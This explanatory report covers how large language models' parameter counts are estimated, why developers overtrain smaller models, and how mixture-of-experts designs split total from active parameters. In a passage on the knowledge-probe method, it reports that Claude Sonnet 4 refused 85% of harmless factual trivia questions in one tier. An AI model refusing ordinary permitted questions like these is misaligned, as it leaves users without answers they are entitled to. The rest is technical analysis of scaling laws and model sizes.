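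Erdil's estimate of around 400 billion parameters for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic's best model at the time, is closer to a guess. With a very well optimised system, Anthropic might have broken even at Sonnet's price and speed with a model as large as the original GPT-4. Erdil assumed that the company charged well above its costs, so the model had to be considerably smaller. Sonnet also stayed fast when given 100,000 tokens of text. The earlier trend implied 10 trillion parameters for late 2024, which is 25 times his estimate for Sonnet and 50 times his estimate for GPT-4o.

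Both figures depend on the unofficial estimate for GPT-4. If that is wrong, the estimate for GPT-4o is wrong in the same proportion.

A more serious weakness is that price and speed depend mainly on active parameters, and Erdil's scaled-down versions kept GPT-4's design. A much sparser model could have the same price and speed with far more total parameters. For example, ITC.ua's *Alibaba introduces Qwen-3 AI with 1 trillion parameters* gives the 2025 price of Moonshot's Kimi K2 as $2.50 per million output tokens. That is a quarter of GPT-4o's late-2024 price, for a model with five times GPT-4o's estimated parameters. Lower profits and better chips may account for some of the difference, but K2 also uses only 32 billion parameters at a time. Erdil's evidence that leading models became cheaper to run is therefore strong, but he has weaker evidence that their total size fell by nearly a factor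 of ten.

### Estimating size from obscure facts

In *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, Li (2026) tried to estimate models' total size from what they know. A model can solve many problems by reasoning, but it has to store facts such as the founding year of a little-known museum. Earlier experiments suggest that a network can store roughly 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model that knows more obscure facts should have more parameters.

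Li, chief scientist of the start-up Pine AI, assembled 1,400 questions in seven tiers of difficulty. An easy question is who composed the ballet *Giselle*. The hard ones are about founding years, minor places or the research fields of little-cited computer scientists. Six reference models, ranging from one with 0.5 billion parameters to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, define the tiers. A question goes into a tier if that tier's reference model answers it correctly and the next weaker one does not. The seventh tier holds questions that none of the six can answer.

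In the first version of the study, from April 2026, Li tested 89 open-weight models of known size and fitted a straight line to their scores:

A = 0.147 × log₁₀(N) + 0.132.

A is the average score over the seven tiers and N is the number of parameters in billions. Under this formula, a model with ten times as many parameters scores 14.7 percentage points higher. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li put its score into the same formula and solved for N:

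N = 10^((A − 0.132)/0.147).

The estimated size grows exponentially with the score, so each additional percentage point raises the estimate by 17%. The estimate for GPT-5.5, then OpenAI's newest model, was 9.7 trillion parameters, six times the size of the largest model used to fit the line. This figure circulated widely on Twitter.

Benjamin and Lawrence (2026), in *sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes*, reran Li's code and found two faults that affected the result.

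One discrepancy was in the scoring. A correct answer earned 1 point, a partly correct answer about a researcher 0.5, a refusal to answer 0, and a wrong answer −1, so a model that guesses often can score below zero on a hard tier. Li's paper stated that such scores remained negative, but his code raised them to zero. This floor helped small models most, because they guess more. Benjamin and Lawrence report that removing it lowered the scores of models below 1 billion parameters from about 0.05 to about −0.39, but those of models above 500 billion only from about 0.57 to 0.51.

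Removing the floors makes the score rise much faster with size, so a given lead in score implies fewer extra parameters. A lead of 0.1 implies 4.8 times as many parameters with the floors, but only 2.3 times as many without them. GPT-5.5 scored above the open-weight models, so its estimated size fell sharply when the floors were removed.

Some of the questions were also faulty. Benjamin and Lawrence flagged 131 as ambiguous or wrong, most of them in the hard tiers. In a quarter of the questions about researchers, at least two well-cited computer scientists shared the name. Another question asked which country Cape Simpson is in, and the only accepted answer was Greenland, although Alaska and Antarctica also have a Cape Simpson.

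The two corrections together lowered the estimate for GPT-5.5 from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion, with a 90% interval from 256 billion to 8.3 trillion. Most of the drop came from removing the floors. In a reply to the post, Li calculated that this change alone lowered his estimate for GPT-5.5 without extended reasoning from 8.8 trillion to 1.9 trillion.

Li has since revised the paper. He removed 89 ambiguous questions and the penalty for wrong answers, so the score is now the share of questions a model gets right. The table gives all three sets of estimates, with two open-weight models of known size for comparison.

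| Model | Li, first version | Benjamin and Lawrence | Li, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 4.1 trillion | 1.3 trillion | 2.0 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4.0 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 0.7 trillion |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.7 trillion | 1.5 trillion | 4.7 trillion |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.8 trillion | 4.7 trillion | excluded |
| DeepSeek-V3 (actually 0.67 trillion) | 0.59 trillion | 0.56 trillion | – |
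| Kimi K2.5 (actually 1.04 trillion) | 3.1 trillion | 0.68 trillion | – |

The size estimates for Gemini 3.1 Pro are inflated because it is one of the reference models. Every question in the sixth tier is there because Gemini answered it correctly, so Li left Gemini out of the revised results.

Comparing the estimates with known model sizes does not settle which scoring is right. The first version overestimated Kimi K2.5's size by a factor of three, and the corrected one underestimated it by a third. Without the floors, the line explains about 82% of the variation in the open-weight models' scores instead of 92%, and the 90% interval widens from a factor of 3 in each direction to a factor of 5.7. One reader of the post cited this worse fit to argue that the floors were a legitimate choice. Benjamin and Lawrence take the sixfold drop as evidence that the method is too sensitive to such choices,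 and they do not defend 1.5 trillion as GPT-5.5's true size.

Li largely agreed. In his reply, he tried ten combinations of penalty, floor and calibration models, and the resulting estimates for GPT-5.5 ranged from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He concluded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models" at present.

The revised version gives GPT-5.5 a 90% interval of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion parameters. Even that may be too narrow, because Li fitted the line to hardly any models above 1 trillion. The method does reasonably well on open-weight models. When Li left out each one in turn and predicted its size from the others, 72% of the predictions were within a factor of two. The worst miss was a 70-billion-parameter NVIDIA model, estimated at 490 billion.

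The new scoring introduces a different bias, because a model that refuses to answer now scores as low as one that knows nothing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused 15% of the questions in the fifth tier, while its successor, Claude Sonnet 4, refused 85%. Their overall scores of 72.6% and 51.1% correspond to about 1.1 trillion and 50 billion parameters on Li's revised line. Anthropic is far more likely to have trained the newer model to be cautious than to have made it twenty times smaller. Li treats the estimates for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

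Two of Li's findings held up in every check Benjamin and Lawrence ran. Recall of obscure facts rises steadily with the logarithm of model size, and for sparse models the total parameter count predicts recall better than the active count. They think Li overstated the second result, because most sparse models in the sample have between about 10 and 40 billion active parameters, so the active count varies little. Still, a sparse model with 600 billion total parameters scored about as well on recall as a dense model of that size. The recall method therefore reflects total size, which price and speed largely miss.

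### What happened to closed models

Both methods indicate that GPT-4o was smaller than GPT-4, but by different amounts. In Li's revised data, GPT-4 scored 68.6% and GPT-4o 65.4%, which correspond to about 620 and 390 billion parameters. This makes GPT-4 1.6 times as large as GPT-4o, compared with 9 times in Erdil's estimates. Li's figure for GPT-4 is only a third of the unofficial 1.8 trillion, but the difference is within the method's margin of error. If both methods are roughly right, OpenAI greatly reduced the number of active parameters and cut the total much less.

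Li's results also suggest that OpenAI's models then grew again. GPT-5.5's estimate is 12 times GPT-4o's on the revised line and 13 times in the first version. If the errors in the two revised estimates are independent, the 90% interval for the ratio runs from about 2 to 60, so some growth is likely, but the amount is very uncertain. The growth may not have been steady, since GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 mostly scored lower than GPT-5. Li takes the jump to GPT-5.5 as a real increase in size.

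The data give little evidence of whether Anthropic's models grew or shrank. Without extended reasoning, the estimate for Claude Opus fell from about 1.3 trillion parameters in version 4.6 to 236 billion in version 4.8, which Li attributes to more frequent refusals. The estimate for Claude Fable 5, a later model, was 3.5 trillion.

Qwen3-Max-Preview allows a rare check on Li's estimates for closed models. Alibaba released it in September 2025 without its weights but said it had over 1 trillion parameters, according to ITC.ua. Li's revised estimate for Qwen3 Max is 606 billion. If the final model is the same size as the preview, that estimate is too low by a factor of at least 1.6, though the error is within the stated interval. Alibaba's statement also confirms that at least one developer of closed models had passed a trillion parameters by 2025.

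### Erdil's two forecasts

Erdil did not expect the decline to last. He thought that most of its causes were one-off changes and that better chips would make larger models affordable. In December 2024, he gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models, such as GPT-5 and Claude 4, would have more parameters than GPT-4. He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold over the following three years.

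The first forecast is probably right for the closed models he had in mind, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it. Li's revised estimates are 2.0 trillion parameters for GPT-5, 2.1 trillion for xAI's Grok-3 and 3.0 trillion for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all above 1.8 trillion. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.1 is below that, at 0.85 trillion, and so is Benjamin and Lawrence's estimate for GPT-5. The uncertainty intervals for all of these estimates include 1.8 trillion, so no single estimate can confirm the forecast or rule it out.

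A fairer comparison is with GPT-4's result on Li's line, about 620 billion parameters, because a bias that affects all the models cancels out. All four new models are above that figure, and three are at least three times as large. The higher estimates might instead mean that newer models store more information per parameter, but neither Li nor Benjamin and Lawrence found such a trend among open-weight models. ITC.ua also gives 5 to 7 trillion for OpenAI's GPT-4.5, but it cites no source, so the figure is almost no evidence of the model's size.

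The forecast would have failed if judged only on open-weight models. DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the largest open-weight models in the table up to mid-2025, both had well below 1.8 trillion parameters.

The second forecast runs until about the middle of 2028. Erdil based it on the cost of serving large models. He calculated that a company could already serve a model of around 100 trillion parameters, but only at about $3,000 per million output tokens and 10 to 20 tokens per second. At that price, using the model starts to cost as much as hiring a person. He guessed that most customers would get better value from models with 1 to 10 trillion parameters that use more computation for reasoning.

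Tenfold growth in three years is 2.15-fold a year. Open-weight models exceeded that pace in the first year, when the largest went from 1.04 trillion parameters in Kimi K2 to 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3. To reach tenfold by July 2028, they would have to grow another 3.7-fold, to 10.4 trillion, or about 1.9-fold a year. Erdil's forecast is therefore at some risk of being wrong if only open-weight models count. It seems more likely to hold for closed models, which probably started from around 2 trillion and would have to reach 20 trillion. The estimated growth from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 was 2.3-fold in Li's revised version and 1.1-fold in Benjamin and Lawrence's.

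## Why do developers train smaller models on more data than the compute-optimal rule advises?

The 20-to-1 rule accounts only for training compute, but a company trains a model once and may then serve trillions of tokens with it. A smaller model needs more training compute to reach the same quality, but uses less compute for every token it serves. Researchers call training past the compute-optimal ratio "overtraining". This is different from overfitting, where a model memorises its training data and does worse on new text.

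### The lifetime cost of a model

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, added the cost of use to the calculation. Hoffmann and colleagues had fixed the training compute and looked for the lowest loss. Sardana's team fixed the loss and looked for the lowest total compute over the model's life,

6ND + 2NS,

where S is the number of tokens the model processes for its users, counting both prompts and answers.

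The best split follows from comparing two ways to improve a model. Making it 1% larger raises both parts of the bill, because training and use both scale with N. Training it on 1% more text raises only the first part. At the optimum, both changes must buy the same reduction in loss per FLOP, which gives

αA/N^α = (βB/D^β) × (1 + S/3D).

When S is zero, the equation is Chinchilla's condition. As S grows, the best model has a larger size penalty and a smaller data penalty, so it has fewer parameters and is trained on more text. The equation has no general algebraic solution when S is above zero, so Sardana and colleagues solved it numerically.

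The method assumes that a developer can estimate demand before training starts, and that demand depends on a model's quality but not on its size. The second assumption probably understates the case for small models, because they answer faster and may attract more use.

### The example of Llama 3 70B

Meta trained the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 on 15 trillion tokens, or 214 per parameter. By the 6ND rule, that took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute would train a model of 229 billion parameters on 4.6 trillion tokens. The constants fitted by Besiroglu and colleagues predict these losses:

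| | Llama 3 70B | Compute-optimal model |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 70 billion | 229 billion |
| Training tokens | 15 trillion | 4.6 trillion |
| Size penalty | 0.081 | 0.054 |
| Data penalty | 0.032 | 0.049 |
| Predicted loss | 1.930 | 1.920 |

Overtraining raises the loss by about 0.010 and produces a model less than a third of the size. The increase is small because the loss curve is nearly flat around its lowest point, so a moderate departure from the best ratio of data to parameters changes the loss little. The compute needed per token, however, falls in direct proportion to the number of parameters. Under the original, faulty Chinchilla constants, the 70-billion-parameter model would come out slightly ahead.

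A difference of 0.010 is still noticeable. By the same formula, Gopher is only 0.026 behind Chinchilla, and Chinchilla did clearly better in tests, though partly because of other changes.

The penalty can also be expressed in compute. A model with 175 billion parameters and 3.5 trillion training tokens would have the same predicted loss as Llama 3 70B and would need 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Meta therefore used about 1.7 times the compute needed to reach that loss. *on ai scaling*, a discussion on LessWrong, offers the rule of thumb that the compute penalty is the cube root of the degree of overtraining. For Llama 3 70B, at 10.7 times the Chinchilla ratio, this rule gives a penalty of 2.2 times, somewhat more than the formula's 1.7.

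The 70-billion-parameter model uses 140 billion FLOP per generated token instead of 350 billion, so after about 12.5 trillion tokens it has saved as much compute as the extra training used. The next table compares models of different sizes that all have a predicted loss of 1.930.

| Parameters | Tokens per parameter | Training compute (10^24 FLOP) | Total after serving 10 trillion tokens | Total after serving 100 trillion tokens |
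|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 20 | 3.7 | 7.2 | 38.7 |
| 100 billion | 73 | 4.4 | 6.4 | 24.4 |
| 70 billion | 214 | 6.3 | 7.7 | 20.3 |
| 50 billion | 860 | 12.9 | 13.9 | 22.9 |
| 40 billion | 3,400 | 32.8 | 33.6 | 40.8 |

Of these sizes, 100 billion parameters takes the least total compute for a demand of 10 trillion tokens, and 70 billion takes the least for 100 trillion. By the condition above, Llama 3 70B is the right size for a demand of about 65 trillion tokens, or 180 billion a day for a year. Because Meta released the model's weights, much of the saving went to the people who run it rather than to Meta.

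By this formula, a model smaller than about 27 billion parameters could not reach the same loss with any amount of text, because the size penalty alone would exceed the whole allowance. Well before that point, the extra training takes more compute than the smaller model saves.

### From FLOP to dollars

Sardana and colleagues calculated the best model sizes for several levels of demand, then repeated the calculation in dollars, which changed the results a great deal. A chip typically performs 40 to 60% of the operations it is capable of during training, but may perform only about 1% when generating text, because it has to produce tokens one after another and spends most of its time fetching parameters from memory. A FLOP used to generate text can therefore cost up to 50 times as much as a FLOP used in training. The dollar calculation assumes this low rate, typical chat requests of 70 input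 tokens and 215 output tokens, and cheaper hardware for serving.

| Quality to match | Tokens served | Fewest FLOP | Lowest cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model | 200 billion | 5.4 billion parameters, 68 tokens each (saves 2.6%) | 2.9 billion parameters, 320 tokens each (saves 34%) |
| 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model | 5 trillion | 16.4 billion parameters, 199 tokens each (saves 16%) | 8.6 billion parameters, 1,410 tokens each (saves 58%) |
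| 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla model | 10 trillion | 41.6 billion parameters, 190 tokens each (saves 12%) | 21.5 billion parameters, 1,260 tokens each (saves 54%) |

Training a smaller model on more data saves a modest amount of compute, measured in FLOP, but it can cut the cost in dollars by more than half. The ratios that minimize dollar cost can exceed 1,000 tokens per parameter. A provider that serves many users at once uses more of each chip's capacity than the 1% assumed in this estimate, which would make the best model size larger.

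The exact sizes also depend on the original Chinchilla constants, which Sardana's team used. With these constants, the compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model is trained on 4.26 trillion tokens, or 61 per parameter, so it is already overtrained by the standard of the 20-to-1 rule. The corrected constants also favour smaller models as demand grows, so the direction of the result is the same.

### Do the scaling laws hold that far out?

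Hoffmann's team had fitted their formula almost entirely to models with fewer than about 100 training tokens per parameter. Harm de Vries had suggested that a model below roughly 30% of the compute-optimal size could not catch up however long it trained. To test extreme ratios, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter, without repeating any text.

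The loss kept falling, and so did the error on a broad set of tests. But only the smallest model was trained on 10,000 tokens per parameter. The next size up stopped at 1,000, and the single 6-billion-parameter run stopped at 20. There could also be a minimum model size even without a plateau, because under the formula the loss keeps falling ever more slowly towards a floor.

The gains from much longer training were smaller than the usual fits predict. The formula overestimated them when the team fitted it to runs with at most 100 tokens per parameter. No version of the formula described the longest runs of the smallest model well. The true penalty for Llama 3 70B may therefore be somewhat above 0.010.

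Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024), in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*, were more successful at prediction. They trained 104 models on three text collections, with up to 6.9 billion parameters and between 5 and 640 tokens per parameter. If α and β are equal, Chinchilla's formula can be rewritten in terms of compute C and the ratio M = D/N:

L = E + (aM^η + bM^−η) × C^−η, where η = α/2.

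The ratio M appears only in the brackets, so overtraining by a given factor raises the reducible part of the loss (everything above E) by the same percentage at every scale. On a chart with logarithmic axes, models with different ratios should lie on parallel lines, and in the experiments they nearly did. A developer who overtrains by a given factor therefore needs a fixed multiple of the optimal compute to reach the same loss, whatever the budget.

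Gadre's team fitted this formula to five small runs and used it to predict the loss of a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 900 billion training tokens. The prediction was within 0.7% of the actual loss, although the large run took 300 times as much compute as the small ones together. One of the five small models had 320 tokens per parameter, which may be why this extrapolation worked better than those Sardana's team criticised. Gadre's team could also predict the average error on 17 tests, but not the error on individual tests. For one common-sense test, the prediction was off by 26 to 82%, depending on the training text.

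An error of 0.7% is small enough for planning an expensive run. At the loss of Llama 3 70B, however, it is about 0.014, which is larger than the estimated overtraining penalty of 0.010, so the estimate shows only that the penalty is small.

### How far developers have gone

In August 2025, Venkat Somala and Yafah Edelman reported in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* that the ratio of training tokens to active parameters in open-weight language models had grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Recent models had been trained on roughly 400 tokens per active parameter, about 20 times the Chinchilla ratio.

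The figures below for models up to Kimi K2 come from Epoch AI. Those for later models are calculated from counts in the *synthetic pretraining tracker* (2026), a personal web page that collects developers' published numbers.

| Model | Release | Design | Tokens per active parameter | Tokens per total parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM | July 2022 | dense | 2 | 2 |
| LLaMA 65B | February 2023 | dense | 22 | 22 |
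| Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | dense | 29 | 29 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | dense | 214 | 214 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | dense | 39 | 39 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | sparse | 400 | 22 |
| Kimi K2 | July 2025 | sparse | 484 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | sparse | 953 | 29 |
| GLM-5 | February 2026 | sparse | 713 | 38 |

If the ratio kept growing 3.1-fold a year from 400 tokens per active parameter in August 2025, it would reach about 740 by February 2026. The two newest models fall on either side of that figure, but two models are not enough to confirm a trend. GLM-4.5, which the Chinese developer Zhipu AI released seven months before GLM-5, already had a ratio of 719, so Zhipu's ratio had stopped rising.

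BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter model from an international research project, was trained on a tenth of the data per parameter that the Chinchilla rule advises. The first tenfold increase from there only brought models up to the rule, so it was not overtraining.

The series also mixes dense and sparse models. *on ai scaling* estimates that the optimal ratio for a model like Llama 3.1 405B is about 37 tokens per parameter, but would be about 220 per active parameter if the model were 97% sparse. Kimi K2 is that sparse, since it uses 3% of its parameters for each token. If the estimate is right, K2's ratio is a little over twice the optimum rather than 24 times. *on ai scaling* is a forum post, so it is weak evidence for the exact number, but if the optimal ratio is higher for sparse models at all, Epoch's factor of 20 overstates how overtrained they are.

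Dense models of similar size nevertheless show real overtraining. The number of training tokens per parameter rose elevenfold, to 248, between LLaMA 65B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 72B, released 19 months later. The largest dense models stayed much closer to the rule, with 39 tokens per parameter for Llama 3.1 405B and 26 for NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter Nemotron-4. Meta trained its 70- and 405-billion-parameter models on nearly the same amount of text, so the smaller one had a far higher ratio.

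Training on 400 tokens per parameter instead of 20 makes the expected model much smaller for the same compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 400 tokens per parameter, C = 6 × N × 400N = 2,400N², so that budget gives a dense model of 0.46 trillion parameters, compared with 2.0 trillion under the 20-to-1 rule. The formula with Besiroglu's constants predicts a loss only 0.008 higher for the smaller model, which would use less than a quarter as much compute to generate each token. However, it would need 183 trillion training tokens, more than four times the 40 trillion that Meta reported for Llama 4 Scout, the highest count in the tracker.

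### Many attempts and long reasoning

Since late 2024, developers have increasingly improved answers by spending more compute at inference. A model may write thousands of tokens of reasoning before it answers, or try the same problem many times. Using ten times as many tokens per answer raises S tenfold, which directly increases the lifetime cost. In the example above, a rise from 10 to 100 trillion tokens reduced the size with the lowest lifetime cost from 100 to 70 billion parameters. A smaller model may need more steps to solve the same problem, which the calculation leaves out.

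Repeated attempts require a different analysis, because they raise quality as well as cost. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, derived what they call Train-to-Test scaling laws for this case. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. A fixed inference budget F, counted per token of output, allows k = F/(2N) attempts, so a model half the size gets twice as many. In the simpler of their two versions, the loss on a task is

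L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β + G/k^γ,

where G and γ are further fitted constants. Reducing N now has a benefit as well as a cost, because it raises k and shrinks the last term. The second version models the success rate directly and allows for some problems being harder than others. Both favour much smaller models with far more training text than Chinchilla's rule does.

To test this, the researchers took 85 models that Porian and colleagues had trained and added 21 overtrained ones. All had fewer than 1 billion parameters. They compared models with equal training compute (2.56 × 10^19 FLOP) and an equal inference budget (2 × 10^9 FLOP per token). That budget allows 27 attempts with a 37-million-parameter model and one with a 901-million-parameter model.

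| Task | Best overtrained model | Best model from the ordinary set |
|---|---|---|
| Last word of a passage (LAMBADA) | 49.9% (37 million parameters) | 27.3% (455 million) |
| Simple reasoning | 57.9% (37 million) | 18.4% (901 million) |
| Simple knowledge | 14.6% (84 million) | 5.8% (901 million) |
| Easy science questions (ARC-Easy) | 0.14% (149 million) | 0.07% (611 million) |

The overtrained models did better on all eight tasks, but two things weaken this evidence. On five of the tasks, both scores were below 10%. The 901-million-parameter models also had only about 5 training tokens per parameter by the 6ND rule, far below the 20 that the compute-optimal rule advises. The fairest comparison is on LAMBADA, where the larger model had about 21 tokens per parameter and the overtrained model still did almost twice as well.

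The measure counts a problem as solved if any attempt is right. This is useful only when something, such as a test suite for computer code, can identify the right answer. The forecasts for large models also extend the fitted curves to 10^25 FLOP, about 400,000 times the compute of the largest runs in the experiment.

Cheap inference also helps with training, because developers now train models on reasoning written by other models or by earlier versions of the same model. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, points out that small overtrained models reduce the cost of producing this reasoning.

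### Distillation and synthetic data

A developer can also get a better small model through distillation, which means training it on the output of a large one. In ordinary training, the text shows the model only which token came next at each position. In the classic form of distillation, the small model, or student, learns to match the probabilities that the large model, or teacher, assigns to every possible next token. These probabilities carry more information because they also show which other tokens were plausible. A simpler form trains the student on text that the teacher has written.

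Chinchilla's formula does not cover distillation, because the student's loss depends on its teacher as well as on N and D. The student's 6ND also leaves out the teacher's compute. Running a dense teacher over a text takes a third of the compute needed to train the teacher on that text. If Meta had run Llama 3.1 405B over all 15 trillion tokens for a 70-billion-parameter student, the run would have taken 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice as much as the student's own training. Distillation therefore makes most sense when the developer already has the teacher or can spread the teacher's compute over several students. With distillation, part of the quality of a small model on sale may come from a larger model that the developer keeps for internal use.

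Synthetic data, meaning text written by models, supplies some of the extra tokens that overtraining requires. According to the tracker, Microsoft's Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters and about 10 trillion training tokens. Synthetic text made up 40% of its training mixture and rewritten web pages another 15%. Arcee, an American start-up, had 17 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, of which over 8 trillion were synthetic. Meta, by contrast, reported no model-written text in the main training of Llama 3.1 405B.

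Small models can write training data with little compute. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA had a Qwen3 model with 3 billion active parameters rephrase web pages into 2.1 trillion new tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, this took about 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, or 2 to 3% of the compute for training Nemotron 3 Nano on its 25 trillion tokens.

### What overtraining costs

The calculations so far apply to a model as it is at the end of its main training run. Developers usually then fine-tune it to follow instructions or store its parameters less precisely, and both steps seem to do more damage to overtrained models.

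In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) examined OLMo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters whose developers published copies from different stages of training. Before instruction tuning, the model kept improving up to 3 trillion tokens. After tuning, the copy trained on 3 trillion tokens scored up to 3% lower on following instructions and about 2% lower on general tests than the copy trained on 2.3 trillion. It performed at the level of a copy trained on 1.5 trillion.

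The published copies all came from one run, so they also differed in learning rate. To rule that out as the cause, the team trained models of 15 to 90 million parameters from scratch, each with a complete learning-rate schedule, and then added random noise to the parameters. The same amount of noise did more harm the longer a model had trained. The loss after adding noise fell at first, while the gains from longer training outweighed this growing sensitivity, and then rose. Fine-tuning at a fixed learning rate produced the same pattern. Gentler fine-tuning delayed the problem, but the model also learned less of the new task.

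In OLMo-1B the decline began at about 2,500 tokens per parameter, more than ten times the ratio of Llama 3 70B. The researchers did not find it in a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on up to 3 trillion tokens, but that is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the test provides little evidence about larger models at extreme ratios. Roberts and colleagues also fine-tuned their models on three of their tasks. The best ratio fell somewhat, as Springer's results would suggest, but it stayed far above 20, and the overtrained models still performed better.

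Low precision is a more direct threat to the savings. Developers often train a model with 16 bits per parameter and then round the parameters to 8 or 4 bits, so that it needs less memory and runs faster. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, measured the damage with a set of 465 training runs, at up to about 1,000 tokens per parameter. The loss added by rounding to P bits was close to

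δ = c × (D/N)^γ × e^(−P/p),

where c, γ and p are fitted constants. (The full formula has separate exponents for D and N, but they came out similar.) The damage grows with the ratio of tokens to parameters, and it grows exponentially as the number of bits falls. For a model that will be rounded, there is thus a point beyond which more training text makes the final product worse. Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each parameter, so that a small error destroys more of it. Springer's noise experiment fits that explanation, because rounding is also a small disturbance of every parameter.

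Most of Kumar's models had 30 to 220 million parameters, and the largest had 1.7 billion, so the point at which extra text becomes harmful for a model like Llama 3 70B is unknown. For a given amount of text, larger models lost less from rounding.

Developers can avoid the problem by training in low precision from the start, so that the parameters adapt to the rounding. In Kumar's formula, this acts like having fewer parameters. *Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (2026) separates two effects. Rounding in the backward pass acts like a loss of training data, which more text can offset, but the error from rounding the parameters themselves may remain even with further training.

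## What does a mixture-of-experts design do to the parameter count?

Overtraining reduces the compute needed to run a model by giving it fewer parameters, and a mixture-of-experts design achieves a similar reduction by leaving most of the parameters unused for any one token. In a dense model, the parameter count measures both the memory the model takes up and the compute it uses per token. A sparse model needs separate counts for these, total parameters for memory and active parameters for compute, and the two can differ by a factor of 30.

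### One layer, step by step

DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and uses 37 billion of them for each token (DeepSeek, 2024). The model is a Transformer with 61 layers, each with an attention part and a feed-forward part. The attention part lets a token take in information from earlier tokens, and the feed-forward part then processes each token separately. In 58 of the layers, DeepSeek replaced the feed-forward part with 257 small feed-forward networks, called experts. One of them, the shared expert, processes every token, and a router chooses 8 of the other 256 for each token.

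A token arrives at such a layer as a list u of 7,168 numbers, and the layer processes it in four steps.

1. The router scores the experts. For each expert i it stores another list of 7,168 numbers, e_i. It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products, and converts the sum to a score s_i between 0 and 1.
2. The router adds a small correction b_i to each score and picks the 8 experts with the highest s_i + b_i.
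3. It divides each chosen expert's score s_i, without the correction, by the sum of the 8 chosen scores. The results are weights g_i that add up to 1.
4. The 8 experts and the shared expert each process u, and the layer adds up the results: output = u + F_shared(u) + Σ g_i F_i(u), where F_i(u) is the output of expert i.

The router chooses experts separately for each token in every layer. Nobody assigns experts to subjects, because the same training run sets both the router's lists and the experts' parameters.

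Training can go wrong if the router favours a few experts. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), the neglected experts then get too little training, and data travels between chips more than necessary. An uneven load also leaves some chips waiting for the busiest one.

Developers usually discourage uneven load by adding a penalty to the loss, but a strong penalty makes the model's predictions worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on the corrections b_i, which affect which experts the router picks but not how much weight their outputs get. After each training step, it lowered b_i by 0.001 for every overloaded expert and raised it by 0.001 for every underused one. It also kept a very weak penalty to prevent extreme imbalance within a single stretch of text.

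The two parameter counts follow from the published dimensions. Each expert consists of three grids of 7,168 by 2,048 numbers, for a total of 44 million parameters.

| Part of DeepSeek-V3 | Stored | Used for each token |
|---|---|---|
| Experts in 58 layers (257 stored, 9 used in each) | 656 billion | 23 billion |
| Attention, three ordinary layers, embeddings and routers | 15 billion | 14 billion |
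| Whole model | 671 billion | 37 billion |

Almost 98% of the stored parameters are in the experts. If DeepSeek had given each layer twice as many routed experts and still used 8 per token, the total would have been about 1.3 trillion, while the active count would have stayed near 37 billion. Because adding experts can raise the total with little change in the active count, a sparse research system could have resolved the 100-trillion-parameter question on Metaculus.

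### Compute follows the active count, memory the total

At 2 FLOP per active parameter, DeepSeek-V3 needs 74 billion FLOP per token. A dense model with 671 billion parameters would need 1.34 trillion, 18 times as much. Training compute differs by the same factor. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP by the 6ND rule, counting only active parameters. The dense model would have needed 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP for the same number of tokens.

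The rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter and training token is less accurate for sparse models than for dense ones. Wan, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Holistic Scaling Laws for Optimal Mixture-of-Experts Architecture Optimization*, point out that the attention computations the rule omits can be a large share of the total when a model has few active parameters. The sparse models they compared needed about 7 to 17 FLOP per active parameter and training token.

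Every parameter has to be in memory, because the next token may use any of the experts. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3's parameters take up 671 gigabytes. Training needs far more memory. For each parameter, DeepSeek stored a high-precision copy (4 bytes), the latest calculated adjustment (4 bytes) and two running averages (2 bytes each). These add up to 8 terabytes, enough to fill the memory of about 100 of the chips it used, not counting intermediate results.

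### Two ratios from one model

The two parameter counts also give two ratios of training tokens to parameters. DeepSeek-V3 was trained on 400 tokens per active parameter, or 22 per parameter if all parameters are counted. For Moonshot's Kimi K2, the figures are 484 and about 15. Compared with Chinchilla's ratio of 20, Kimi K2 is extremely overtrained if only active parameters are counted and slightly undertrained if all are.

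In the calculation behind Chinchilla's figure, the parameter count N determines both the model's quality and the compute it needs. In a sparse model, the compute depends on the active parameter count, but the quality could depend on either the active or the total count.

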